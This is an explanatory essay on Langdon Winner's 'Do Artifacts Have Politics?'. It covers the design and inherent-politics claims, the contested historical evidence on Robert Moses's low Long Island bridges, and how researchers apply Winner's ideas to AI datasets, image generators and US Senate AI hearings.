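# Langdon Winner's "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" and Its Use in Debates about AI

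## What does Winner mean by saying that artifacts have politics?

*Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner, 1980), by the American political theorist Langdon Winner, argued that machines, structures and technical systems can embody particular forms of power and authority, and that people should judge them for this as well as for their cost, efficiency and pollution. The essay appeared in the *Modern Technology* issue of *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, and Winner reprinted it with small changes in his 1986 book *The Whale and the Reactor*. *Langdon Winner Awarded 2020 John Desmond Bernal Prize* (Gallagher, 2020), his university's announcement of a career prize, called the essay one of the most widely read and cited writings in science and technology studies, the study of how science, technology and society shape one another. In the preface to the book's second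 edition, Winner (2020) joked that his "once bizarre heresy" had become "a weary truism".

An artifact, here, is any made thing or technical system, from a bridge to a power grid. By "politics," Winner means the arrangements of power and authority among people, and what people do within those arrangements, not party opinions. The question is whether people who build a bridge or a reactor also settle, by building it, who gives orders to whom and who gets access to what.

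Winner argues that to understand the politics of a technology, we have to study the object itself as well as the society around it. He grants that this looks wrong at first, because politics seems to belong to people and not to things. Social scientists held a more careful version of this objection, which he calls the social determination of technology. On this view, only the social and economic system around a technology matters. Winner thinks the view usefully corrects technological determinism, which holds that technology develops by its own logic and then shapes society to fit. Taken literally, though, it would mean that technical things do not matter at all. A scholar who had found the powerful people behind a machine would have nothing left to explain, and studying a power plant would be no different from studying tax policy. Winner makes two separate claims about how objects matter,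 one about their design and one about technologies that are inherently political. He considers examples of the first "fairly straightforward", and arguments for the second "much more troublesome and closer to the heart of the matter".

### The design claim

According to the design claim, choices about a flexible technology's form or arrangement can settle who gains power, whether or not anyone intended it. Winner's first example is Robert Moses, who built much of twentieth-century New York. Moses had about two hundred overpasses on Long Island's parkways (landscaped roads for private cars) built too low for twelve-foot buses. Winner, following Moses's biographer Robert Caro, says that Moses did this out of class bias and racial prejudice, and that the low overpasses kept poor and Black people, who relied on public transit, away from his park at Jones Beach.

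Later scholars have disputed that story, but Winner's next case does not depend on it. In the middle 1880s Cyrus McCormick II put pneumatic molding machines, new and largely untested, into the foundry of his reaper factory in Chicago, at an estimated cost of $500,000. Drawing on the historian Robert Ozanne, Winner explains the purchase as part of McCormick's fight with the National Union of Iron Molders. McCormick saw the machines, which unskilled workers could run, as a way to "weed out the bad element among the men", meaning the skilled workers who had organised the union's Chicago local. The castings were worse than before and cost more. McCormick abandoned the machines after three years, but by then he had broken the union.

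Other accounts support the motive. Macmillan's *Haymarket and the Specter of Labor Radicalism*, from a US history textbook, describes McCormick as determined to smash the union. But the machinery was only one of the means used against it. Octane Press' *The Haymarket Affair* also mentions a lockout in February 1886, non-union replacements and 300 armed Pinkerton detectives, so it is hard to say how much the machines contributed to the union's defeat. The remark about weeding out the men is the main evidence of motive, since the bad castings alone could mean that McCormick had simply misjudged an untested machine.

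Winner worries that his examples of Moses and McCormick look "almost conspiratorial". So he turns to the buses, buildings, sidewalks and plumbing fixtures that stopped many disabled people from moving about freely and in effect shut them out of public life. He thinks these designs came "more from long-standing neglect than from anyone's active intention", but the exclusion was just as real. After the disability movement of the 1970s drew attention to it, designers and builders began to change many artifacts. These changes are evidence for the design claim, because they show that a bus or a building could have had another form all along and still done its job.

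Winner's fullest example of political effects that nobody intended is the mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California worked on from the late 1940s. The machine cuts the plants, shakes the fruit loose and, in later models, sorts it electronically. It does this in one pass, whereas crews of pickers had gone through a field three or four times. Plant breeders supplied a hardier but less tasty tomato to survive the handling. Harvesting by machine saved about five to seven dollars a ton, but a harvester cost more than $50,000 and made sense only for large growers. Winner reports that the number of growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while output rose, and that mechanisation had eliminated some 32,000 jobs by the late 1970s. He notes that Friedland and Barton (1976), in *Tomato technology*, cleared the developers of any wish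 to concentrate the industry. But agricultural research at public universities had for decades tended to serve large farm businesses, so that in Winner's phrase "the technological deck has been stacked" well before anyone designs a particular machine.

The figures are somewhat uncertain. Carlisle-Cummins, in an article for the university's Davis campus, reports that 4,428 of 5,000 growers went out of business within five years and gives the same figure of 32,000 lost jobs. That job figure is gross. According to Choices' *Innovations for a shrinking agricultural workforce*, the harvester also increased demand for workers in processing plants, and its overall effect on farm labour is unknown. The same article cites an estimate by the economists Andrew Schmitz and David Seckler of gross social gains of around 1,000 percent, far more than the losses. This does little to weaken Winner's argument,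 since he never denies the gain. He is concerned with who received it, and the article also says that nobody compensated the losers.

A more serious problem is that Winner calls the machines "compatible only with a highly concentrated form of tomato growing", which sounds like his other claim, about technologies that bring a fixed order with them. The harvester fits the design claim only if engineers could have built a smaller or cheaper machine that spared the small growers, and Winner does not describe one. He mentions only that the later addition of electronic sorters changed the machine's effects on wealth and power in California farming, without explaining how. The case is therefore good evidence that a technology can redistribute power without anyone intending it, but weaker evidence that another design would have had different effects.

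The design claim does not require intent, though people often summarise it as if it did. Loeb, in *Does Facebook Have Politics?*, a sympathetic review of the 2020 edition, describes the claim as concerning an artifact "designed in such a way as to settle a particular larger issue". He also describes the inherent-politics claim in terms of technologies "designed to function within" a certain political organisation, although that claim holds that the designer has no say. Winner is partly responsible for this confusion. For the 1986 reprint, he rewrote the bridge passage so that the overpasses became the work of "someone who wanted to achieve a particular social effect", and in his 2020 preface he supposed that people find the bridges fascinating because the constraints were "insidiously covert". A reader who knows only the bridges will naturally conclude that artifacts become political through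 conspiracy and that proof of an innocent designer would refute the design claim, but such proof would not refute it for the sidewalks or the harvester.

People make two kinds of choice about a technology. They decide whether to adopt it, as in the 1970s disputes over pesticides, dams and supersonic airliners. They also decide which features to give it, such as where a power line runs or who has access to an organisation's computers. The historian David Noble's comparison of two ways of automating machine tools illustrates the second kind of choice. Record/playback machines repeated the movements of a skilled machinist, while numerically controlled machines ran on programs that engineers could write away from the shop floor. The basic components were similar, yet Winner reports that the choice between them had crucial consequences for the struggle between management and labour. As with the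 tomato harvester, a machine shifts power between groups of people, but in this case Noble can compare it with an alternative design.

Winner thinks people have by far the most freedom when they first introduce a technology. Equipment, investment and habit then fix their choices in place, and the original flexibility "vanishes for all practical purposes". He compares the early decisions to passing a law or founding a state, and wants citizens to take the same care over them. A commentator in The New Atlantis accepts the tendency but finds "vanishes" too strong, and gives the example of people who despise Microsoft Word but still feel locked into it. Winner's own cases support the milder wording, since McCormick got rid of his machines after three years and builders eventually altered the sidewalks.

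### The inherent-politics claim

Winner's second claim is that some technologies require, or are strongly compatible with, a particular political order however people design them. If this is right, arguing over such a technology's features will not help much, and the decision that matters is whether to adopt it. In the 1986 text, Winner strengthened the claim by adding a word, writing that to choose such a technology is to choose "unalterably" a form of political life. This claim is much harder to defend than the design claim, because its defender has to show that there is no workable alternative with different effects on power, while a defender of the design claim has to point to one.

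Winner models the argument on Friedrich Engels's *On Authority*, a short polemic of 1872 against anarchists who wanted to abolish authority. Engels asks readers to suppose that the revolution has happened and the workers own the factories. In a cotton mill, the cotton still goes through at least six operations, mostly in different rooms, and the working hours still depend on the steam engine. Everyone has to start and stop on time, whoever owns the mill. Railways need the same discipline to avoid accidents. On a ship in danger, everybody's life depends on "the instantaneous and absolute obedience of all to the will of one".

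Winner reads this as a case for hierarchy, in which workers subordinate themselves "to the persons in charge of factory operations". Engels claims less than that. He defines authority as the imposition of another's will upon ours, which makes a majority vote a form of authority too. He says mill workers can settle their questions through a delegate or, "if possible", by voting, and a railway can be run by a committee that carries out the majority's resolutions. Only the ship needs a single commander. For factories, then, Engels argues that some decisions must bind everyone, which is compatible with a fairly democratic factory. Winner points out that Karl Marx seems to have drawn a different conclusion about the same machines, since in *Capital* he expected mechanisation to make the hierarchical division of labour obsolete.

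In a more modern case, the business historian Alfred Chandler argued in *The Visible Hand* (1977) that nineteenth-century railroads needed a hierarchy of salaried managers to move goods safely and regularly over long distances, and that traditional family firms mostly could not do this. Winner is impressed by the argument but does not fully accept it. He writes that the evidence tends to show that many large technical systems are "highly compatible with centralized, hierarchical managerial control", but he treats whether they require such control as a separate question. He mentions car assembly teams in Sweden and worker-managed plants in Yugoslavia, which others had offered as evidence that it is not necessary.

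Winner draws two distinctions between such arguments. A technology *requires* an order if people cannot in practice run it without that order, much as a car requires wheels; it is *strongly compatible* with an order if the order merely fits it best. The social conditions that a technology requires or favours can be *internal* (power relations inside the organisation that runs it) or *external* (power relations in the surrounding society). Engels wrote about internal conditions and treated society at large as a separate question. The advocates of solar power wrote about external conditions. They argued that solar energy suits, but does not require, a democratic and egalitarian society, because it makes sense to build solar equipment in small, scattered units that local people can understand and control. The environmentalist Denis Hayes, whom Winner quotes on his first page, made a much stronger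 claim about nuclear power. Hayes wrote that its spread "must lead society toward authoritarianism" and that safe reliance on it "may be possible only in a totalitarian state".

| | Internal conditions | External conditions |
|---|---|---|
| **Required** | Engels on authority in mills, railways and ships; the atom bomb's chain of command | Hayes on nuclear power and the totalitarian state |
| **Strongly compatible** | Large industrial systems and centralised management | Solar energy and a democratic society, according to its advocates |

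Winner himself classifies Engels, the atom bomb and the solar advocates. The classifications of Hayes and of large industrial systems follow from wording that Winner quotes or uses.

Winner does not think that research alone can decide whether a technology requires a particular social order. Someone has to judge which steps are practically necessary and weigh that necessity against other moral claims, such as a worker's right to take part in running the factory. He observes that in societies that depend on large technical systems, people tend to put practical necessity first without weighing it against those claims. Someone replies "that's no way to run a railroad", and talk of justice or equality starts to sound naive. In many instances, Winner writes, calling a technology inherently political amounts to saying that this has happened. This thesis is more modest than Engels's because it concerns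 which reasons people will take seriously. It could be true of a railroad even if the workers were able to manage it themselves.

### The bomb and plutonium

Winner drops his caution when he discusses the atom bomb, which he himself calls "an inherently political artifact". He argues that because the bomb is so destructive, it must be controlled by a centralised and rigidly hierarchical chain of command that shuts out any influence that might make its workings unpredictable. The social system inside the organisation that controls the bomb must therefore be authoritarian: "there is no other way". On his account, this holds for any regime that has the bomb, whatever the character of its rulers.

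The conclusion applies only to the internal conditions of the system that controls the bomb. A democracy can own the bomb and remain a democracy, although Winner thinks it must work to stop the habits of nuclear command from spreading to the rest of government. Strict control is also necessary only for a particular purpose. A bomb under slack control would still explode, but its owners couldn't be sure when. Practically everyone wants that assurance, so the argument is hard to resist here, and Winner admits that the bomb is a special case.

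He then turns to nuclear electricity, whose political effects would extend to ordinary citizens. He assumes that uranium for reactors is running out and that the industry proposes to replace it with plutonium, a by-product of the reactors. Widespread use of plutonium fuel would give terrorists and organised criminals more chances to steal it. Governments would then want extraordinary measures to guard it and to recover it if it were stolen. Nuclear workers and ordinary citizens "could well become subject to" background checks, covert surveillance, wiretapping, informers and even emergency measures under martial law.

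Winner relies for the legal steps on Russell Ayres's law review article *Policing Plutonium* (1975), which explains the mechanism in more detail. In the fuel cycle of the time, plutonium stayed mixed with reactor waste so radioactive that a thief would have needed massive lead containers. With recycling, it would be separated out, shipped to fuel plants, made into new fuel and stored at reactor sites, and it could be stolen at every stage. Separated plutonium needs no heavy shielding, and the methods for building a crude bomb were already public. Inventory checks could not rule out theft, because the permitted margin of error, 0.5 percent, would let a careful employee remove enough for a bomb little by little, so security would have to depend on vetting and surveillance. Ayres cited early signs of this: in 1974 Congress had authorised investigations into the "character, associations, and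 loyalty" of plutonium workers, and a plant in Oklahoma had given its workers lie detector tests that included a question about union membership. Once the danger of theft was real, he predicted, "the case for governmental infringement of protected rights will seem compelling".

Ayres, however, was writing about plutonium recycling, not about reactors as such. He says that the safeguards of the previous two decades had posed no serious threat to civil liberties, and he wants legislators to consider the harm to liberty before they allow recycling. Winner extends the concern to nuclear power as a whole. He writes that nuclear engineers who believe better reactors and waste systems can fix the industry's social effects are "dead wrong in that faith", and he asks what toll nuclear power will take on human freedom in the long run. But his reasons mostly concern plutonium fuel. Unless uranium runs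 short, recycling looks like a feature that people can still accept or reject after adopting nuclear power, which would make the technology more flexible than he allows.

Some of the claims about nuclear power in "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" come from other writers and go further than Winner's own. Hayes predicts authoritarianism, and Ayres predicts pressure on courts and legislatures. Jerry Mander, whom Winner names only in an endnote, says that anyone who accepts nuclear plants also accepts a "techno-scientific-industrial-military elite" to run them. Winner quotes this remark to illustrate what "required" means. Winner himself asserts that the bomb needs an authoritarian command, that the threat of plutonium to civil liberties is "not a trivial one", and that the nuclear optimists are wrong. He also concedes that in a world of human-made systems nothing is "required" in an absolute sense.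 He expects that once the plants are running, people will find the arguments for adapting social life to them more and more natural, and will dismiss those who object as "dreamers and fools".

Winner calls his overall position "both/and". Some technologies are flexible and some are not, and a single transport or communication system may have both flexible and intractable parts. Disputes about a technology are often really disagreements about how flexible it is. Winner does not accept solar advocates' claim to have found an intrinsically democratic technology, since the results will depend on the particular hardware and the institutions people build around it. In the same issue of Daedalus, Daniel Spreng and Alvin Weinberg give an example of such institutions. Two dozen households that ran their own small power plant would need a maintenance man or a rota, and perhaps a power subcommittee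 of the condominium board. Winner might have welcomed the subcommittee as self-government, but Spreng and Weinberg see it as a demand on people's time that a central utility would spare them.

The authority a technology requires depends on context, even where the technology seems least flexible. Winner allows that a ship at sea may well require a single captain and an obedient crew, as Plato and Engels insisted, but a ship out of service at the dock "needs only a caretaker".

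## Is the story of the low bridges true, and does the argument depend on it?

The story of Moses's bridges contains four claims: that the overpasses were unusually low, that Moses kept them low to stop buses, that he did so out of racial or class prejudice, and that the bridges kept people away from Jones Beach. Any of these could be true without the next, and each needs different evidence.

The story comes from Robert Caro's biography *The Power Broker* (1974), which relies on two interviews for it. The first was with Sidney Shapiro, a close associate of Moses and a former chief engineer of the Long Island State Park Commission. Caro writes that Moses told Shapiro to build the bridges over the new parkways too low for buses, so that buses had to take local roads and the trips became "discouragingly long and arduous". The second was with Lee Koppelman, a regional planner on Long Island. Decades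 after Moses built the parkways, Koppelman noticed a low bridge while driving, bought a yardstick and measured the next one at eleven feet at the curb. "I knew right then what the old son of a gun had done," he told Caro. Koppelman inferred Moses's intention from the bridge's height, so Caro's only witness to that intention is Shapiro, who spoke to him some forty years after the event.

In *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999), the German sociologist Bernward Joerges looked for other sources for Moses's intention, especially earlier ones, and found none. The Columbia historian Kenneth Jackson told him that several generations of students had checked episodes in Caro's book, and that many appeared doubtful or tendentious. Moses wrote an outraged reply to Caro in 1974 but never published it. In the passages Joerges quotes, Moses calls Caro's views on engineering "ridiculously amateurish" but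 does not mention the instruction to Shapiro.

### How low were the bridges?

Joerges thought the bridges were ordinary and that Moses "did nothing different on Long Island from any parks commissioner in the country". Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning at Cornell, had also long doubted Caro's story. In 2017 he checked the bridges' heights for a Bloomberg article, *The True Measure of Robert Moses (and His Racist Bridges)*, which Bunk excerpts. He compared the twenty original bridges on the stretch of the Southern State Parkway that led towards Jones Beach with twenty on three parkways in and around Westchester County, north of the city. He counted only arched stone or brick-clad structures that were already standing or under construction when Moses began work. Braverman (2017) quotes the results in *The low-down on Robert Moses and the Southern State*.

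| Parkway | Bridges | Average clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Southern State (eastbound) | 20 | 2.73 m (about 9 ft) |
| Bronx River | 7 | 2.94 m (9 ft 8 in) |
| Hutchinson River | 7 | 3.08 m (10 ft 1 in) |
| Saw Mill River | 6 | 3.13 m (10 ft 3 in) |

The Southern State bridges are about a foot lower on average than those on the other parkways, though only about eight inches lower than those on the Bronx River Parkway. Four of them have less than eight feet of clearance, compared with one on the other three parkways combined, according to a passage from Campanella's article quoted in History News Network's *Sometimes it Comes in Handy to Understand Historical Examples of Systemic Racism*. Joerges was therefore wrong about the height, and Campanella concluded that "Sid Shapiro was right".

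That conclusion is stronger than the measurements allow. They give Shapiro's story some support, because if he had invented it, the bridges might not have turned out lower than the Westchester bridges they were modelled on. But a tight budget or a taste for low arches could explain the heights as well as a wish to stop buses could. Winner also writes of twelve-foot buses, and by these averages a twelve-foot bus could not have used the Westchester parkways either. If Moses only wanted to stop buses of that size, he could have copied the Westchester bridges exactly. Building a foot lower would have mattered only for vehicles around nine or ten feet tall, so the argument from height to motive would be better if someone established how tall the buses of the 1920s were.

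### Did Moses mean to keep buses out?

American engineers who corresponded with Joerges gave him two innocent explanations for the low bridges. First, parkways were closed to commercial traffic, including buses. Second, Long Island already had good transport, so nobody could justify the considerable cost of higher bridges. The ban was much older than Moses. Nineteenth-century park authorities kept heavy wagons, and usually horse-drawn sightseeing omnibuses, off their parkways because they thought of a parkway as a long, thin park with a drive through it. NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* quotes a passage in which Campanella says that the ban was essential to the look of a parkway and "had nothing to do with racial discrimination".

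Shapiro explained why Moses would have had reason to order low bridges even if the law already kept buses off the road. Ein Habar (2023), in *Path Dependence*, a legal study of urban highways, quotes him from page 952 of Caro's book: "you could change the legislation. You can't change a bridge after it's up." Caro gave slightly different words to Christopher Robbins of Gothamist in a 2016 interview, excerpted among kottke.org's *posts about Robert Caro*. In that version, legislation "can always be changed", and a bridge is merely "very hard to tear down". The printed version is the one to quote, but the reasoning is the same in both, and it is sound. Joerges unintentionally supports it by mentioning one American parkway of the period that did admit buses, the road from Washington to Mount Vernon, where the bus companies won an exception after long and heated debate. Someone who wanted to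 keep buses out permanently had reason to worry about a similar campaign on Long Island.

Another difference between a rule and a bridge is that a driver who has never heard of the ban can break it, but he still cannot get a tall coach under a low bridge. In April 2018, a coach full of students returning from spring break hit a low overpass on the Southern State, seriously injuring six passengers. The police said the driver "obviously wasn't aware of the parkway system" and its restrictions.

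So the ban neither refutes nor supports Caro. Shapiro's answer removes a reason for thinking that the story must be wrong, but it doesn't independently confirm the story, because Shapiro is also its source.

The argument from cost has a similar weakness. In 2021 Jackson told the Washington Post that "Caro is wrong" and that Arnold Vollmer, whom he described as the landscape architect in charge of the bridges' design, had attributed their height to cost. This leaves one colleague's recollection against another's, both reported secondhand. Cost would explain why Moses built no higher than he had to, but not why the builders in Westchester, who also had to pay for their bridges and kept buses off their roads, went a foot higher, unless their budgets or terrain were different. The two explanations are also compatible, since an official who disliked buses would have been glad to save the money.

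Moses's other decisions are mixed evidence. He vetoed a branch of the Long Island Rail Road that would have run to Jones Beach, which Caro takes as part of the same plan. But Campanella found that the original plan for Jacob Riis Park in the Rockaways, another of Moses's beaches, included bus drop-off areas, and photographs from the time show people using them. So Moses had no general policy of keeping buses away from the sea, though if Shapiro was right, he had one for Jones Beach in particular. It seems more likely than not that Moses was happy for the bridges to exclude buses, and quite possible that he ordered it, but the evidence for the order still depends on Shapiro.

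### Race or class?

Caro's book separates the motives of class and race more than most retellings do. He writes that Moses restricted trains and then buses to limit the use of state parks by "poor and lower-middle-class families". He describes further measures against Black visitors, whom Moses considered dirty. Buses needed permits to enter state parks, and Black groups that chartered buses found it very hard to get them, especially for Jones Beach. In the book, the bridges obstructed people without cars, and the officials who issued permits discriminated by race. By 2016 Caro had merged the two motives, telling Robbins that Moses wanted to keep out "poor people, particularly poor people of color".

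The makeup of the city's population also suggests that the barrier was one of class. The historian Vincent Cannato, in *Buttigieg's 'Systemic Racism' Claim Is the Leftist Myth About Robert Moses*, notes that less than 5 percent of New Yorkers were Black in 1930, and that large-scale migration from Puerto Rico began at least fifteen years later. In its first decades, a barrier to buses would have mostly affected white working-class people. Moses certainly held them in contempt too. Frances Perkins, in a recollection that reached Caro through Shapiro, described how he talked about ordinary people: "lousy, dirty people, throwing bottles all over Jones Beach".

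None of this clears Moses of racism. He complained of "scum floating up from Puerto Rico", and even Joerges calls him a "structural racist", meaning that he carried out policies that he thought were progressive but that left the racial order unchanged. But a racist official can still have other reasons for building low bridges. The evidence of a racial motive is good for the permits but rather thin for the bridges, and Winner's essay goes a little beyond the passage in Caro when it gives both class bias and racial prejudice as reasons for the bridges.

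### Did the bridges keep people away?

Joerges notes that many readers wrongly take the parkways to have been the only way to the beach. The railway across Long Island had run since 1877, and a dense network of ordinary roads ran beside and across the parkways. (He also lists the Long Island Expressway, but Moses was still building that in the 1950s, so bathers could not have used it in 1930.) *Do artefacts have ambivalence?* (Woolgar and Cooper, 1999), a reply to Joerges in the same issue of *Social Studies of Science*, went further and printed a bus timetable. According to Berry (2015), writing on a mailing list for historians of technology, Woolgar and Cooper had discussed with the editor whether to publish the timetable alone, as "the shortest definitive refutation ever published". Cannato mentions a timetable from the summer of 1937, in which the North Shore Bus Company advertised several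 buses a day from Flushing, in Queens, to Jones Beach.

Caro said that buses to Jones Beach had to take the local roads, which made the trip long enough to discourage people. His passage about permits makes sense only if some buses arrived. A timetable therefore refutes the claim that buses could not reach the beach, but it does not refute Caro. Testing his version would require comparing journey times and passenger numbers with what a bus on the parkway could have achieved, and neither side has done this.

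Caro's own count of visitors is weaker evidence about the bridges than it looks. He told Robbins that he and his wife once stood in the main parking lot at Jones Beach, counted people as white, Black or other, and saw almost no Black visitors. But everyone they counted had presumably come by car, and the bridges do not stop cars. The count is evidence that Black New Yorkers stayed away, but for some reason other than the bridges, such as the permits, the beach's reputation or the cost of a car. Joerges, who admits that he relies on impressions from correspondents, similarly says that few poor Black people seemed to visit even in the 1990s, when many more of them drove. He also quotes a 1951 report in which Moses blamed an 80-cent one-way fare for sending low-income families to overcrowded Coney Island.

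Historians have not settled the matter. In November 2021 Pete Buttigieg, then US Transportation Secretary, used the story as an example of obvious racism in design. The Washington Post first defended him, but its fact-checker Glenn Kessler reexamined the story after the historian Peter Shulman told the paper that it had been largely debunked. The excerpts in History News Network's *Fact Check* set Joerges and Jackson against Campanella, who had changed his mind. Kessler advised Buttigieg to keep to what is "historically unimpeachable". In Newsday's *Biden plan engenders debate over infrastructure and racism*, Campanella called Buttigieg's broader claim about racism in American highways "essentially true", but said "classism" was the more accurate word.

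### Joerges's deeper objection

Joerges also had an objection to Winner's argument that does not depend on the facts about Long Island. He argues that the power people associate with built things comes from authorisation, meaning the rules about who owns them, who may use them and who may speak for them. That power, he writes, "is not to be found in the formal attributes of these things themselves". On this view, the ban kept buses off the parkway, and the bridges only symbolised the ban. Joerges allows that a building's form can itself constrain people, but "only rarely and in the most trivial senses".

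Joerges connects this with a contrast between two ways of explaining social order. "Control" theories explain it as the result of somebody's plan, and their usual example is Jeremy Bentham's Panopticon, a prison whose layout was meant to reform the inmates. "Contingency" theories explain it as the unplanned outcome of many people acting for their own reasons, and Joerges suggests the Tower of Babel as their example. He puts Winner with the control theorists and looks for a middle position, from which researchers would study how people keep renegotiating the rules for using a bridge long after it is built.

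Authorisation matters, as the permits at Jones Beach show, but Joerges's objection goes too far as a general claim. A high curb can stop a wheelchair user who has every legal right to use the sidewalk. Shapiro's remark illustrates the same problem, because a legislature could have quickly let buses onto the parkway, but they still would not have fitted under the bridges. The objection is right that the effects of a form depend on its surroundings. A low bridge burdens the poor only while they travel by bus, and it also stops luxury coaches. Winner could accept this, since he wants people to study the surroundings too.

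Joerges also criticizes a narrower claim than Winner's design claim. In what he calls Winner's "design-version", someone wills a social outcome and then transfers that intention into an artifact. He says the bridges are Winner's only immediately plausible case of this, which overlooks McCormick's molding machines. His description also makes intention essential, although he concedes in a footnote that, for Winner, the most important examples go beyond the categories of "intended" and "unintended".

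Woolgar and Cooper thought Joerges was too eager to get the facts straight. They called the bridges an "urban legend", a story that changes with each telling and that evidence can never settle, and they warned against concluding that anyone had "definitively established Moses' true intentions". This seems inconsistent with their own use of a timetable as evidence. In his rejoinder, *Scams Cannot be Busted* (1999), Joerges denied that debunking had been his main point. He said he had meant to argue that teachers should handle parables with care, and that Winner's theory is doubtful for any artifact, not only for bridges. His denial is only partly convincing, because he wrote in the abstract of his first paper that the story "turns out to be counterfactual". He explains, however, that a reviewer had asked for more proof and that he thought the historical part had grown too large.

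Joerges also predicted in his rejoinder that the story would be cited less in future, because he thought it was useful only to theorists of control. It has hardly fallen out of use. PolitiFact and a cabinet secretary used it in 2021, Ein Habar opens a legal study with it, and Lindgren and Holmström's *A Social Science Perspective on AI* retells it as fact, citing Woolgar and Cooper as its source.

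Winner's nearest thing to an answer came before the 1999 exchange. In 1991 Woolgar accused him of treating one contestable reading of the bridges as their definite effect. Winner replied in 1993 with "Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty", an attack on social constructivism, the approach that explains a technology's success by how different groups interpreted it and what they wanted from it. In a passage that the historian Thomas Haigh quotes in the mailing-list discussion with Berry, Winner complains of "an almost total disregard for the social consequences of technical choice". He argues that constructivists explain why one device beat its rivals but seldom ask how its success affected people. When Joerges interviewed him in 1994, he said more bluntly, "My point is not explanatory, it is about political choices."

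This is a fair criticism of what constructivists choose to study, but it doesn't work as a defence of the bridge story, because a moral judgement about consequences needs the consequences to be real. If the bridges kept nobody from the beach, there is no reason to condemn them, however bad Moses's intentions were.

### What is left of the design claim without the bridges

The historian James Sumner points out in the same discussion that the bridges take up only three paragraphs of Winner's essay, although his students always end up arguing about them. If Caro was wrong about everything except the height, Winner would lose his neatest example of a deliberate exclusion hidden in an ordinary-looking detail. He would still have McCormick's machines as an example of deliberate effects, and the tomato harvester and the inaccessible buildings as examples of unplanned ones. One false example does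 not refute the design claim, but it gives a reason to distrust anyone who infers a designer's motive from an object's shape.

The bridges illustrated how long a physical choice can last better than these other cases do. McCormick, for example, scrapped his machines after three years. Caro's chapters on the Long Island Expressway, which the podcast episode *The Power Broker #10* from 99% Invisible discusses in detail, provide a better replacement. Planners asked Moses to take an extra fifty feet of land along the route so that the city could later build a railway down the middle. Moses refused, even though the city and state would have paid for it and Chicago was already doing something similar. Low-density suburbs then grew up around the road, and Caro argues that their residents lived too far apart for a later railway to serve them well.

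This case also comes from Caro, and his view of what the railway would have achieved is an estimate. Moses showed his attitude to the people who might have used it in 1945, when he told the Nassau County bar association to consider "what income levels" it wanted to attract. But the argument depends on a workable alternative and a lasting difference in who could get to the city without a car, not on that speech or any private instruction to an engineer. The planners had described the alternative before Moses built the road, but by the time they finished a full proposal for the railway, construction had gone so far that they had to call their own plan obsolete.

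## How do AI researchers use the claim that design choices distribute power?

Writers on AI still use the bridges, mostly as an analogy for software that treats some groups worse than others. *(How) Do Artefacts Have Politics?* (Longo and Coeckelbergh, 2026) mentions two early cases. In 2004, Lucas Introna and David Wood argued that facial recognition software resembles the bridges because each "by its very design, includes certain interests and excludes others". In 2018, Taina Bucher called algorithms a "really blatant example of that same logic" because they order and filter what people see.

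Recent retellings leave out the doubts about the story. Newton and Dhole (2023), in *Is AI Art Another Industrial Revolution in the Making?*, state as fact that Moses chose the clearances to keep buses "filled with low-income people and racial minorities" off the parkways. Connolly (2024), in *Public Computing Intellectuals in the Age of AI Crisis*, gives the same motive, misdates the bridges to the 1950s and dates Winner's essay to 1986, when it was reprinted. Longo and Coeckelbergh, otherwise careful readers of Winner, also treat the bridges as an instrument of racist segregation. The story has clearly found new readers in computing, whatever has become of Joerges's prediction elsewhere.

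The bridges are also a poor match for some of the systems these writers compare them to. Newton and Dhole report that image generators tend to depict young white men unless the prompt specifies otherwise. They call this an "unconscious bias", whereas Moses, on their account, acted deliberately. Winner's inaccessible sidewalks would be a closer comparison. But a skewed picture does not shut anyone out, so a writer who draws the analogy still has to identify who loses access or authority because of it.

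Newton and Dhole come closer to Winner's concern when they discuss artists' work. They compare image generators with McCormick's molding machines because both let people without the old skills do a skilled worker's job. They also note that stock photography companies usually pay the creator 15 to 40 percent of each licence. Shutterstock, one of the largest, partnered with OpenAI, banned uploads made with other companies' generators, and promised a fund for artists whose work had been used to train the software. These decisions were political in Winner's sense because they determined which machine-made pictures could compete on the site and how artists would be compensated.

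Connolly takes from Paltieli the argument that the bridges were political but "also eliminated politics". To keep poor people off a beach by law, officials would have needed bylaws and police, and would probably have faced the press and the courts. A low bridge could do the same without any debate. Long Island is an awkward example because Moses also had a ban on buses and a permit system, but the argument works for software. A bank that wrote down a rule against lending in one neighbourhood would have to defend it, while a model that picked up the same pattern from old loan records could turn people down without anyone having proposed the rule.

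### Studying the choices

Other researchers have used Winner's question to examine how people make technical choices. In *Do Datasets Have Politics?*, Scheuerman, Hanna and Denton (2021) asked it about the image datasets that researchers use to train and test computer vision systems. They gathered about 500 datasets, sampled 114 of the publications that introduced them, and coded what the creators wrote about collecting data, what makes data good and the people involved. They found that the creators valued efficiency over care, universality over context, impartiality over acknowledging their own standpoint, and work on models over work on data.

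This fits the design claim well, because each preference has an obvious alternative. A team can collect fewer images and ask the people in them for consent, or say whose judgement the labels reflect. But the study documents only the values the creators expressed in print, and it does not show that those values changed anyone's power. Showing that would require following a dataset into use, for example from its labels to a police force's face recognition system and the people it misidentifies.

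Reiber's short workshop paper *Working towards a dialectical understanding of the political ideology within technological projects* (2026) suggests a way to find alternatives that a project's designers did not consider. Reiber asks which values guide a project, which constraints it accepts as real, and what action it proposes. His example is Mechanism Design for Social Good, a research agenda that Rediet Abebe and Kira Goldner published in 2018, which uses algorithms and market rules to widen access to opportunity. On housing, the agenda proposes better ways to run waiting lists and priority groups, but it treats housing's status as a market asset as given and doesn't consider changing it. Reiber examines only the agenda's proposals, not the results of its projects. His question about constraints is still useful for the claim that design choices distribute power, because that claim depends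 on whether a workable alternative existed.

Research on AI policy has also used the tomato harvester example. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, starts from Winner's account of the machine's critics. An organisation representing farmworkers sued University of California officials for spending tax money on research that benefited "a handful of private interests". Many people dismissed such critics as "antitechnology" or "antiprogress". Leach asked whether similar assumptions about progress were protecting AI companies, and chose early hearings on AI because Winner thought people have the most freedom to choose when a technology is new.

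She analyzed the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. She classified the witnesses by the interests they represented, then coded passages of one to six lines and grouped them into themes. She found three beliefs that industry witnesses often voiced and senators took up: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies' success serves American values. She calls the last belief AI nationalism.

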